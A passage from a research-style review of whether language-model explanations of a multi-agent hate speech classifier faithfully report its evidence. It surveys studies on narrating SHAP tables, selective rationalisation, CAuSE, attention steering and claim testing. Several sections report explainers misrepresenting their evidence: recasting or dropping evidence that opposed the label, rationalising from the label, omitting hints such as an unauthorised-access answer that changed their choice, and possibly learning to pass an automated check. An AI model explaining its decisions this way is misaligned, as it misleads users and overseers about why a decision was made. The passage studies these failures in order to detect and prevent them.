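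Training can reduce these errors. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for using image tools when this made its rationale more accurate than one written without tools. The share of supported statements rose from 73.3–81.4% to 94.5–97.8%, and accuracy was close to or above that of the best competing method. However, the reward and the final test used the same kind of automated check, so the model may partly have learned to write statements that pass this check. Scores for safety attribution improved less, and on one dataset they hardly changed (from 76.6 to 76.8), which suggests that a model can learn to describe a meme accurately and still misunderstand what is wrong with it.

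A classifier that receives only the rationales cannot check them against the post. If agents often invent a particular detail when a post is hateful, that detail will help predict the label, and the classifier will learn to rely on it in training. Giving it the post as well would make checking possible, but the training described so far rewards only the right label.

### Repeating an agent's error

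An explanation can still be faithful to the classifier when an agent is wrong, as long as it presents the agent's statement as something the classifier relied on and not as a fact. Suppose the context agent claims that the author of the hostel post had threatened the residents before, although nothing in the input supports this, and the classifier gives the claim a lot of credit. Two explanations are possible:

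- "This post is hateful because its author had threatened the residents before."
- "The classifier relied mainly on an agent's statement that the author had threatened the residents before."

An agent's statement about a post can be false even though the classifier relied on it. The classifier did rely on it if deleting the statement would remove most of the rationale's contribution. Correcting the agent's error in the explanation would make the explanation less faithful, because the classifier used the uncorrected text. An explainer could report the statement and add that the post does not support it.

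A developer who has tested only the whole rationale should claim only that the classifier relied mainly on the context agent's analysis, which included this statement. The developer could still quote the statement in the explanation, but the user would not know whether the classifier had responded to the alleged threat or to the agent's tone.

The second explanation gives the author something specific to dispute. They can point out that they never threatened anyone and ask for a new decision without the agent's claim. But they still don't know why the agent made it. If the agent was reacting to their username, it may invent a different reason next time.

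## Whether an explainer told to follow the weights does so

Even if the rationales contain the evidence and the weights measure how much the classifier uses it, the explainer still has to report the weights accurately. The closest tests are of systems in which a language model turns a table of numerical contributions into prose. That task is easier in one respect, because the tables usually show whether each item counted for or against the prediction, which attention weights do not show.

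### What the instruction changes

The weights in the prompt give the explainer information about the classifier, but an instruction to follow them does not guarantee that the explanation depends on them. A capable language model can write a fluent case for "hateful" from the post and the label alone.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that predicts whether borrowers will default, and had a small language model, Phi-2, explain the predictions. The prompt listed the main factors, each with a signed number showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. One applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow the same amount, and the system put the chance of default at 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to spend the loan on a venture. According to the system's numbers,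 the age, the income and the venture all lowered the risk. Phi-2 did not mention the size of the loan, which had raised the risk far more than any other factor.

Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2's background knowledge about lending overrode the numbers. That could explain how Phi-2 treated the venture, which sounds risky, but not how it treated the income, since a high income normally counts in a borrower's favour. Phi-2 may instead have written from the label, since the prompt described the risk as high and Phi-2 presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for high risk. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right or to estimate a failure rate. Phi-2 is a very small model from 2023, so stronger models may do much better.

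### When the leading rationale opposes the label

In the hostel example, the most heavily weighted rationale found no slurs and counted against the label. An explainer with instructions to follow the weights could respond in several ways:

- **Report it:** "The classifier gave the most weight to an analysis that found no slurs or insults."
- **Recast it as support:** "The post avoids slurs, which is typical of veiled hate speech."
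- **Drop it:** "The post celebrates an arson attack on refugees."

The first sentence is accurate, but a reader will wonder why the post was still labelled hateful. The explainer would need the contributions to answer that, because they show that the other two analyses outweighed this one.

Recasting the rationale follows the instruction but misrepresents the decision. This would be hard to detect by changing the weights. If the context rationale had the largest weight instead, the explainer would start with the arson attack, so its text would still depend on the weights, as a faithful text should. A test would also have to check whether the text gets the direction of each rationale right.

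Dropping the rationale produces the most convincing explanation, but that explanation is a rationalisation, even though the reason it gives contributed a lot to the score.

### How accurately language models restate a table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, measured how closely narratives written by language models match the numbers they explain. They trained classifiers to predict whether a football team would win a "man of the match" award, whether a borrower was a good credit risk and whether a student would pass. For each prediction they calculated SHAP values, which use Shapley values to estimate each feature's signed contribution. Four language models then each wrote a short narrative about the prediction from a table of its four most important features.

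GPT-4o read each narrative and listed the features it mentioned, their apparent order of importance, the direction of their effects and any values quoted. The researchers compared this list with the table to get three scores:

- **Rank agreement** is the share of features in the right place in the order of importance.
- **Sign agreement** is the share whose effect the narrative describes in the right direction.
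- **Value agreement** is the share of quoted values, such as the number of goals, that are correct.

The automated reading found errors in all 60 narratives that the researchers had based on scrambled tables, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people.

With detailed instructions, sign agreement ranged from 96.2% to 99.6% across models and runs. Members of the research team who wrote narratives from the same tables scored about 97%. Rank agreement varied more, from 82.0% to 97.5% for the models and from 93.6% to 96.6% for people. Swapping two neighbouring features counts as two rank errors, so this score somewhat understates the texts' accuracy.

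Agreement was lower when the prompt said less about what to emphasise. Across the four models, sign agreement was 95.8–98.8% with the detailed prompt and 76.8–92.4% with a shorter prompt containing the same data. Rank agreement fell from 82.4–92.5% to 63.7–79.6%. Some of the difference may come from vague wording, since a narrative that never makes the order clear also loses points. Even so, it clearly helps to tell a language model to report the order and direction of the evidence.

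Sign agreement covers only the features a narrative mentions, so in the hostel example, a narrative that left out the most inconvenient feature could still score 100%. Rank agreement would fall if the top feature were omitted, because all the others would move up a place, but not if the last one were omitted.

### When the table contradicts common sense

In another experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the models false tables. They reversed the order of the four features and flipped every sign, but kept the feature values and descriptions. A table might now show that scoring goals had reduced a team's chance of the award. As in the thought experiment in the first section, the record of how the classifier used its evidence changes while the case stays the same.

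The models mostly followed the false order. Their rankings matched the true one for at most 6.2% of features, whereas a random order would have matched it for about 25%. They followed the false signs less often. The table below shows how often they described a feature's effect in the opposite direction to the one given in their input, with ranges covering four runs.

| Model | Signs contradicting a correct table | Signs contradicting an inverted table |
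|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

So the texts did depend on the record, but less when the record was implausible. In the student data, the models most often changed the sign for the number of courses a student had previously failed. It is especially hard to explain why more failures would help. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their general knowledge instead of the table when the two conflicted.

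In this experiment, departing from the table made the narratives more accurate about the classifier, because the researchers had falsified the table. The same habit causes errors when a surprising table is correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports a case in which a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance. An engineer looking for faults would want to know about this kind of oddity, and an explainer that replaces it with the expected effect makes the classifier look more sensible than it is.

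Agents' rationales may make the problem worse because, unlike a table row with a name and a few numbers, a rationale is persuasive text that already suggests what it is evidence for. If the record contains only weights, the explainer also has to infer each rationale's direction, mainly from the label and common sense.

### Checking and revising the text

He and Martens tried to correct such errors by adding critics. They started with 100 narratives that DeepSeek-V3 had written about predictions in five datasets, including two on diabetes and stroke. They chose the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement. Sign agreement was still 95.8%, rank agreement 90.0% and value agreement 99.0%, yet 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. The share of narratives with an error is more relevant than the average accuracy per feature, because a user reads one whole explanation at a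 time.

In the simplest version of the system, an evaluator compared the narrative with the table and reported which features had errors in rank, sign or value. A narrator then revised the text. Another version added a critic that explained how to fix each error, and a third also included a critic that looked for awkward transitions and other coherence problems. The same language model performed all the roles. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives the evaluator still considered wrong after two revisions.

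| Model | Errors reported | Corrections suggested | Corrections and coherence critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right correction themselves, while the other models benefited from more specific advice. The coherence critic undid most of the improvement and, with Mistral, left more errors than at the start. It often suggested grouping all the positive factors together, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. Sometimes it suggested reversing an effect to match common sense. Asking for an explanation that is both faithful to the weights and pleasant to read may create the same conflict.

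Further revisions did little for most models. After nine revisions, the evaluators still flagged 27 narratives across the five models, but He and Martens attributed 23 of these to the evaluators misreading the text. The remaining problem was often ambiguous language. If one factor "slightly" improved a team's chances and another gave them a "minor" boost, it is unclear which mattered more.

These results are encouraging, but the scores should be read with some caution because the same evaluator guided the revisions and judged the final texts. Performance also dropped on longer tables, with GPT-5's rank agreement after two revisions falling from 96.8% with four features to 82.9% with eight. A system with three or four agents has a shorter list to report, though it has to summarise a passage of text for each.

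### Prompts that improve appearance

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to whether an explainer follows its record. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that approximates a classifier's behaviour near one input with a decision tree, a series of simple threshold questions. One language model turns the tree into text, and another simplifies that text for the user. Twenty-five people rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplified text scored higher for simplicity (4.4 against 2.8) but slightly lower for completeness (3.1 against 3.4). Four language models acting as critics preferred the simplified version in about 82% of comparisons.

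None of these ratings measures rank, sign or value agreement, and Serafim and colleagues leave the effect of simplification on fidelity to future work. This effect needs checking because simplification can add information, as it does in one of their examples. The original rule classifies an iris as the species *virginica* based on measurements such as a petal length above 2.26 cm. The simplified text calls the petals long and adds that the measurements strongly match what is typical of the species. That may well be true, but the rule contains no information about what is typical.

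Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested prompts for explanations more directly. Ten language models judged the sentiment of film reviews or whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then tried to change its answer by editing the text as little as possible, and judged the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the answer changed, since this suggests the model knew what its answer depended on.

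One prompt had the model identify the main reasons for its answer before editing them. The edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the answer less often. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, edits changed the answer most often when the original answer and the editing task were simply kept in one conversation. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons first can make explanations look better without making them reflect the decision better.

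Part of the drop may simply be due to smaller edits, which are less likely to change an answer even if they target the right words. The models were also explaining their own answers, whereas the explainer describes a separate classifier. Still, the study shows that agreement with human reasons and faithfulness can move in opposite directions when only the prompt changes. Model size had a clearer benefit, with each doubling associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that changed the answer.

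Tapwal and colleagues found a similar effect in language models that compare two summaries. In one test, they padded a summary with redundant text to see whether the models would prefer it and praise its detail. With an ordinary prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations echoed the misleading cue, depending on the model. When the prompt told the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn, the share rose to between 48% and 70%.

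A third method reduced it to between 15% and 26%. The judge first wrote notes with supporting quotations, and then had to score the summaries using only those notes. This worked by fixing the evidence before the judge stated a preference. The explainer in the hate speech example cannot do the same, because its prompt already contains the label. All five judges were fairly small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger explainers.

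### The case for instructing the explainer

Instructing an explainer to follow the weights requires no retraining and works with any language model. The comparison of short and detailed prompts suggests that the instruction also improves accuracy.

Developers can also check the text against the record. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: whether every factor in the explanation was in the prompt, whether each factor's direction is right and whether the most important factor appears. Their own example would have failed all three. For agents' rationales, a developer could run the first and last checks using the weights alone, but would need the contributions to check direction. The revisions by He and Martens show that a language model can often correct errors once a check has found them.

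Asking a model for its reasons without giving it any record appears to work much worse. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial data and reported which way each feature had influenced them. Gemma-2-9B agreed with SHAP values on the direction only 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking it for rationales raised this to 57.2%. The paper suggests that the models relied on what the feature names implied. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison with the 96% or more that language models achieved when given the SHAP values.

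A good record also helps readers predict the model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, naming the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest improved predictions of a question-answering model's answers by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for naming a random sentence. Most of the improvement therefore depended on which sentence the explanation named, and an explainer that replaced the top-ranked sentence with a more persuasive one could lose that improvement.

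### Accurate copies of misleading numbers

The claim requires the explainer to report the weights accurately, but even an accurate report will mislead if the weights misrepresent the classifier's decision. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, like He and Martens, assume without testing that the SHAP values correctly describe the classifier.

In the hostel example, an explainer could match the weights' ranking perfectly and still put the wrong rationale first. More revisions would not help, since an evaluator comparing the text with the weights would find nothing to correct.

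Signed contributions would solve this for a classifier with a linear head, but in more complicated models the contributions can depend on the estimation method. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near a single input. Across a sample of loan applications, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. The feature that LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. A language model could therefore copy either list accurately, and the main reason it gave users would still depend on which method produced the list.

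## Explainers tied to the classifier by design, training or checking

An explainer told to follow its record may still depart from it, and the record itself may be wrong. Researchers have tried to tie explanations more closely to decisions by limiting what the classifier reads, training the explainer on the classifier's internal values, steering the explainer's attention as it writes, and testing its claims by rerunning the model. They developed these methods for other systems, so each would need some adaptation to work with agents' rationales.

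### Letting the classifier read only the selected evidence

An attention-weighted classifier takes in at least a little of every rationale, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Hard selection avoids this by giving the classifier only the evidence the explanation will show.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks to do this with beer reviews. A selector marks each word of a review as kept or dropped, and a predictor estimates the reviewer's rating from the kept words alone. For a rating of a beer's appearance, the selector might keep only "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Training minimises the average of

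(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where y is the true rating, ŷ is the prediction, and zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises gaps, so the kept words tend to form phrases. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. It samples selections at random from its own probabilities, and training makes the ones with a low cost more likely.

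The researchers checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. The table shows how often the chosen words came from a sentence about the right aspect, compared with a similar number of words chosen by attention weight.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
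| Hard selection | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selector kept only 7% to 14% of the words. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility. The argument for faithfulness comes from the design. The predictor never receives the dropped words, so they cannot contribute to its output, a property that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion".

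A selector could choose among agents' rationales in the same way. If it kept only one, the score for the label would be b + w·v, where v is that rationale's vector. With b close to zero, the classifier could output "hateful" only if the rationale supported that label. An explainer given only that rationale could not then recast an opposing rationale as support or mistakenly credit an unused one.

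A developer cannot get this result by removing rationales from a classifier that has already learned to use all of them. In the hostel example, keeping only the most heavily weighted rationale would change the score from 0.73 to −0.2 and the label to "not hateful". The selector and the classifier have to learn together. Even then, selecting a whole rationale does not show whether the classifier responded to the rationale's observations or its tone.

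### How selection can settle on poor evidence

Training the two parts together can trap them. Suppose a text has two sentences and the first is more informative. If the selector happens to start with the second, the predictor learns to use that one and handles the first badly. Choosing the first sentence would now increase the error, so the selector keeps choosing the second. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* names this problem interlocking and illustrates it with the following losses, where lower is better:

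| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best possible loss is 1, but a system with a loss of 2 is stuck. Changing the selector alone raises the loss to 10, and changing the predictor alone raises it to 20.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The expected loss is p + 20(1 − p) with the first predictor and 10p + 2(1 − p) with the second. Even if the system always uses the better of these two predictors, its loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1. The paper proves that whenever the predictor is the best one for the current selector, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities, so its low points are at the extremes and training can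 end up at the wrong one.

Soft attention is easier to train because both sentences reach the predictor. Under certain conditions its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. But the paper sketches a case in which minimizing the loss gives the *less* informative sentence the larger weight, so even a perfectly trained attention model could have misleading weights.

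The paper's system, A2R, uses both methods during training. The selector produces one set of attention weights. One predictor reads the whole text scaled by those weights, and another reads only text sampled using the weights as probabilities. Training improves both predictors and narrows the gap between their outputs. After training, A2R uses only the predictor that reads selected text, so the exclusion guarantee still applies. On two synthetic and two real datasets, A2R reduced interlocking and its selections agreed better with human judgement.

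Another failure can leave accuracy intact. The selector reads the whole input, so its choice can reveal the label. Suppose the selector uses the context rationale to identify hateful posts, then always picks the wording rationale for those posts and the target rationale for harmless ones. The classifier could then label posts accurately just by detecting which agent wrote the text. The explanation for a hateful post without slurs would be that it contains no slurs. The exclusion guarantee would hold in the narrow sense that the classifier never received the context rationale, but that rationale would still have determined the label through the selector's choice.

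*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its selection network developed such signals in most cases, usually through the position of the selected sentence. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reviews earlier remedies and finds the strongest improvement when the selector and predictor share one encoder. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which adds a network that predicts the label from the unselected text. If that network predicts well, the selector has left out useful evidence. With only three agents, a developer could also rewrite an unselected rationale and see whether the label changes.

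### Training the explainer on the classifier's internal values

Hard selection requires a new classifier. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, leave the existing classifier unchanged and train an explainer on its internal values. Their classifiers label combinations of images and text, such as memes, and each has an encoder, which produces a single vector, and a head. The explainer works in four steps:

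1. A small network converts the classifier's vector into a form that GPT-2, an early language model, can take as the start of a text.
2. GPT-2 writes an explanation that normally includes a label, such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".
3. An aggregator compresses GPT-2's output into a vector of the same size as the classifier's.
4. A copy of the classifier's head predicts a label from this vector.

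Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_text + L_label + L_swap + L_match

L_text rewards GPT-2 for reproducing reference explanations. L_label penalises differences between the original head's label probabilities and the copy's, and L_match penalises differences between the two heads' parameters.

L_swap uses interchange interventions, which transfer neuron values from one run of a network into another. Suppose a researcher runs a classifier on post A and records the values of some neurons, then runs it on post B but overwrites those neurons with the values from post A. Any change in the output for post B shows what these neurons do, separately from the rest of the network. CAuSE performs the same swap in the original head and the copy, using a random fifth of the neurons each time, and L_swap penalises differences between the two outputs. This is stricter than requiring the same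 labels, because two networks can give the same labels while computing them quite differently.

The researchers tested four classifiers on three datasets: offensive memes, pictures paired with sentences they may or may not support (e-SNLI-VE), and questions about pictures (VQA-X). People wrote the reference explanations for the last two datasets. GPT-4o wrote them for the memes, and people edited about half of the explanations for offensive memes in the test set. L_text uses an explanation only if the classifier got the label right, because a human reason for the correct label would not explain a wrong one.

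To measure faithfulness, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues alter the classifier's vector until the classifier's label changes, then give the altered vector to the explainer and check whether its label changes to match. The final score combines this agreement with the share of outputs that contain a usable label. The full system outscored versions that used only L_text or only L_text and L_label in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Its scores ranged from 25.1 to 80.8 out of 100.

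The benefit varied by classifier. On the memes, the score for one classifier rose from 18.2 with L_text alone to 52.7 with all four losses, but the score for another fell from 45.2 to 25.1 when the researchers added L_swap and L_match.

### Whether the guarantee reaches the printed sentence

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a proof that the trained explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, meaning that corresponding interventions on the two have the same effect. The proof applies to the whole chain, including the aggregator and the copied head, but neither runs when the system explains a decision to a user, who sees only GPT-2's sentence.

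The aggregator is the weak point. At each position in the text, GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and normally prints a word with a high score. The aggregator first adds up these scores across positions. The sum discards word order, so it may be nearly the same for "the post mocks the attackers, not the residents" and "the post mocks the residents, not the attackers". It also includes the scores of words that GPT-2 never printed, and the copied head could learn to recover the label from those scores, regardless of the reason stated in the sentence.

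The proof doesn't rule out false explanations. It is meant to show, for a simplified case with two neurons, that training makes GPT-2 and the parts around it reproduce the classifier's vector unchanged. A system could do that through the hidden scores while printing a false reason.

The faithfulness score has the same limitation because it compares labels. An explainer that wrote "offensive because it insults Muslims" about every offensive meme could get a perfect score as long as its labels were right. In one published case, CAuSE explains that an antisemitic meme promotes stereotypes about Muslims. The classifier may have made the same mistake about the target, or the explainer may have repeated a common phrase from its training data, and the score would be the same either way.

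In a more promising example, the classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture shows a storm, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see this as evidence that the classifier used a shortcut, and they may well be right. Confirming this would require testing the classifier on a colour version of the picture.

The study tests the reasons only indirectly. A language model is given a map of the words and image regions that LIME marks as influential, then ranks the explanations from the three versions of the system. A three-way tie would give each version 1 point, and the full version averaged between 1.01 and 1.15, depending on the dataset. This advantage is small, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if LIME identified the right words and regions.

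### Comparing a prompt with a direct connection

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* compares a prompted explainer with one connected to the classifier's internal values. The prompted version, described earlier, receives the classifier's predicted probabilities as text. In the connected version, a two-layer network converts the classifier's internal vector into a few extra vectors at the start of the explainer's input. Training updates this network and the explainer but not the classifier. The paper includes no interchange interventions.

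| Measure (out of 100) | Prompt only | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators' labels (F1) | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Exact matches with annotators' labels | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Word overlap with annotators' explanations | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Similarity in meaning to annotators' explanations | 51.0 | 53.4 |

These differences could be noise, because the test set has 50 items and four annotators, and the paper reports no significance tests. The paper evaluates what it calls faithfulness by comparing texts, for example by checking whether one logically follows from another. Such comparisons cannot show whether the explanation depends on the classifier. One prompted explanation ends with "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)", apparently copied from the prompt. These probabilities may be the only part of the explanation that certainly came from the classifier, and they give no reason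 for the label.

A better test of faithfulness would be to keep the prompt the same, substitute the internal vector from another input, and check whether the explanation changes to match.

Both this system and CAuSE give the explainer the vector that the classifier's last layers take as input. With agents, that would be the pooled vector, which merges the rationales, so the explainer might not be able to tell which agent supplied what. Passing each weighted vector separately would preserve that information. For a classifier with a linear or additive head, a table of contributions would probably work better than passing either the pooled vector or the separate ones, because people can check a text against it.

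### Steering the explainer as it writes

Without any training, *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) directs a language model's attention towards the evidence behind its answer while it writes the explanation.

To measure faithfulness, they adapt the hint test that Chen, Benton and colleagues used on reasoning models. When a hint pointing to a wrong option changes the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they ask for the reasons behind the choice. They count an explanation as faithful if it uses the hint to justify the answer. Another language model judges this, and it agreed with human reviewers in about 93% of the cases they checked.

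The steering begins with a relevance map. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's answer and passes credit backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each token of the question (a word or part of a word) has a relevance score Rᵢ between 0 and 1. As the model writes each token of the explanation, the method changes its attention to the question:

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + αRᵢ

where Aᵢ is the ordinary attention weight on token i and α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 0.06, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, a token with an attention weight of 0.01 and a relevance of 1 rises to 0.07, while one with a relevance of 0.1 rises only to 0.016. The change comes after the softmax, so the weights no longer sum to one. If α is too high, the text becomes repetitive, and the researchers chose the strongest setting that mostly avoided this.

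They apply the rule in layers 17 to 19. In Llama, the score for the chosen answer starts to rise sharply around layer 17, which suggests that its answer starts to become fixed there. In a smaller test, the rule also worked better in these layers than in neighbouring groups of three.

The table shows the share of explanations that used the hint when the researchers simply asked for reasons. Each figure covers 1,000 questions on which that type of hint had changed the model's answer.

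| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, steered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Professor's recommendation | 36.1% | 47.7% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 17.3% |

Steering helped with every type of hint, but most explanations still left the hint out, except when Qwen was given a hint from a professor. A more pointed question often helped more. When the prompt asked Llama for the true reason and for any hint external to the question, the share of explanations that mentioned the unauthorised-access hint rose from 8.6% to 48.3% without steering, and to 62.3% with it. However, that prompt works by telling the model what kind of influence to look for, which a user would not normally know.

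Alon and colleagues also tested attention as a guide to evidence by replacing the relevance scores with attention from the answering step, using 100 questions for each type of hint. Without steering, 4% of explanations used the hint about unauthorised access. The figure was still 4% when they reused the attention layer by layer, 7% when they traced attention through all the layers, and 16% with relevance scores. Relevance scores did better for all four types of hint, though only by 49% to 45% over traced attention for the professor's recommendation. The comparison favoured the attention methods, since the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best result for each.

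The test includes only cases where the hint changed the answer, so it cannot show how often steering makes a model credit a hint it had ignored. A steered model can also point to the right evidence but describe it poorly. One steered explanation mentions the professor and then gives "10 ≤ 10 ≤ 10 ≤ 10 ≤ 16" as part of its reasoning.

In all these experiments, the model explains its own answer. An explainer for a separate classifier would need relevance scores from that classifier. A developer could convert each rationale's contribution into a score and assign it to every word of that rationale in the explainer's prompt. But relevance scores between 0 and 1 have no sign, so the developer would still need to tell the explainer which rationales counted against the label.

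### Testing the draft by running the model

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, have a language model draft an explanation and then test it. Their system, FAX, splits the draft into claims about the target model and records the evidence for each. If a claim rests only on an approximate method such as SHAP, or on the language model's background knowledge, FAX plans up to three tests of it. Each test changes the input and reruns the target model. FAX keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits unresolved ones or marks them as uncertain.

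The researchers tried FAX on a survival game in which three trained players had different goals: finding diamonds, hoarding items and avoiding fights. A draft explanation might claim that a player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX could remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still made the pickaxe.

To score an explanation, the researchers have a separate run of a language model use it to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered scenes. They then run the player in those scenes to check the predictions. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative, which only displayed the output of several explanation methods. FAX without its testing step scored 17%.

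The improvement came from the tests, not from the extra chance to rewrite. On identical drafts, a version that reflected on its text without testing anything did no better than the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 22 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 16 to 28). This is some of the clearest evidence that asking a language model to reconsider its explanation is a poor substitute for testing it.

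Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that reports a few simple, tested behaviours may lead to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX and the scoring procedure also use the same tool to edit scenes, which may give FAX an advantage. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations help people.

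They also warn about standard tests on tabular data, such as records of diabetes patients or loan applicants. These tests score an explanation on how well it predicts whether a change to the input will raise or lower the model's output, and random guessing gives 0.50. A language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, slightly better than FAX at 0.70. It could infer that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes because a sensible classifier would usually learn that.

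To separate common sense from knowledge of the classifier, the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers. The language model without access to the classifiers fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Common sense could also produce high-scoring explanations of a hate speech classifier.

FAX's approach suits a classifier of agents' rationales well, because deleting a rationale or sentence and rerunning the classifier is easy. However, the test should use scores as well as labels. FAX treats a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. In the hostel example, the label stays "hateful" whichever rationale is removed, so a test based only on labels would reject two true claims about what supported the decision.

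Testing also covers only what the draft says, so if the draft never mentions that the wording rationale counted against the label, testing will miss the omission.

### Cost, access and what each method secures

The methods act on different links between the post and the explanation, so their scores can't be compared. The table shows what each method would need, and what it would provide, in a classifier of agents' rationales.

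| Approach | Access needed | Main cost | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection | Ability to train the classifier | Joint training that can get stuck; loss of unselected evidence | The classifier reads only the selected rationales, though the choice itself can carry information |
| Training on internals (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) | Classifier's internal values and reference explanations | Training about 450 million parameters for each classifier and dataset | Agreement between the explainer's label and the classifier's, but not the truth of the stated reason |
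| Steering (Alon and colleagues) | Internal values of the explainer, plus reliable relevance scores | One extra backward pass for each decision | More mentions of influential evidence, but no guarantee |
| Testing claims (Kim and colleagues) | Ability to edit the input and rerun the classifier | About 2.6 times as many tokens as the same system without tests | The tested claims, but not what the explanation leaves out |

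For a system with a few agents, I expect testing to offer the most for the effort, since it works with an existing classifier and any capable language model.

 Hard selection is worth considering when a developer is building a new classifier anyway and can accept losing some combinations of evidence.

All four approaches start from rationales the agents have already written, so none would reveal that the target agent had reacted to a username but written about newcomers.

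## How to test whether the explanation is faithful

Each study so far tests one link of the pipeline, usually in a different kind of system. To find out whether the explanations are faithful, a developer would have to test every link on the same posts. The experiment has four steps: changing the rationales to see which changes affect the classifier's score, changing the weights to see which changes affect the explanation, checking the explanation against the score changes, and comparing it with texts from explainers that are not given the weights.

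The test needs plenty of posts like the hostel example, where the weights and the contributions rank the rationales differently, because when the rankings match, an explainer that copies the weights will usually name the right rationale. The test also needs an ordinary random sample to show how often the rankings differ.

### Changing the rationales

For each post, the developer changes one rationale at a time and calculates

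Δᵢ = s − sᵢ

where s is the classifier's original score for the label and sᵢ is its score after the change to rationale i. When the change is a removal, a positive Δᵢ means that the rationale supported the label.

The simplest change is to remove the rationale. The developer can also replace it with one in the same agent's usual style that reports nothing relevant, or reverse its finding and leave the rest unchanged. In the hostel example, a reversed rationale from the context agent would say that the post condemns the attack instead of celebrating it. If the score barely changes after this reversal, the classifier was probably responding to something else in the text, such as the mention of violence.

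Changing one rationale can also shift the attention weights of the others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore measures effects in language models twice, once with the original attention held fixed and once with attention recalculated. The developer should choose the main measure in advance, because the two can rank the same rationales differently, as zeroing and renormalising do.

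We can then judge how far to trust the weights by counting how often the most heavily weighted rationale has the largest Δ and how often its Δ is negative.

The benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues turns removal into two scores for the evidence that an explanation cites:

comprehensiveness = p(all evidence) − p(all except the cited evidence)

sufficiency = p(all evidence) − p(cited evidence only)

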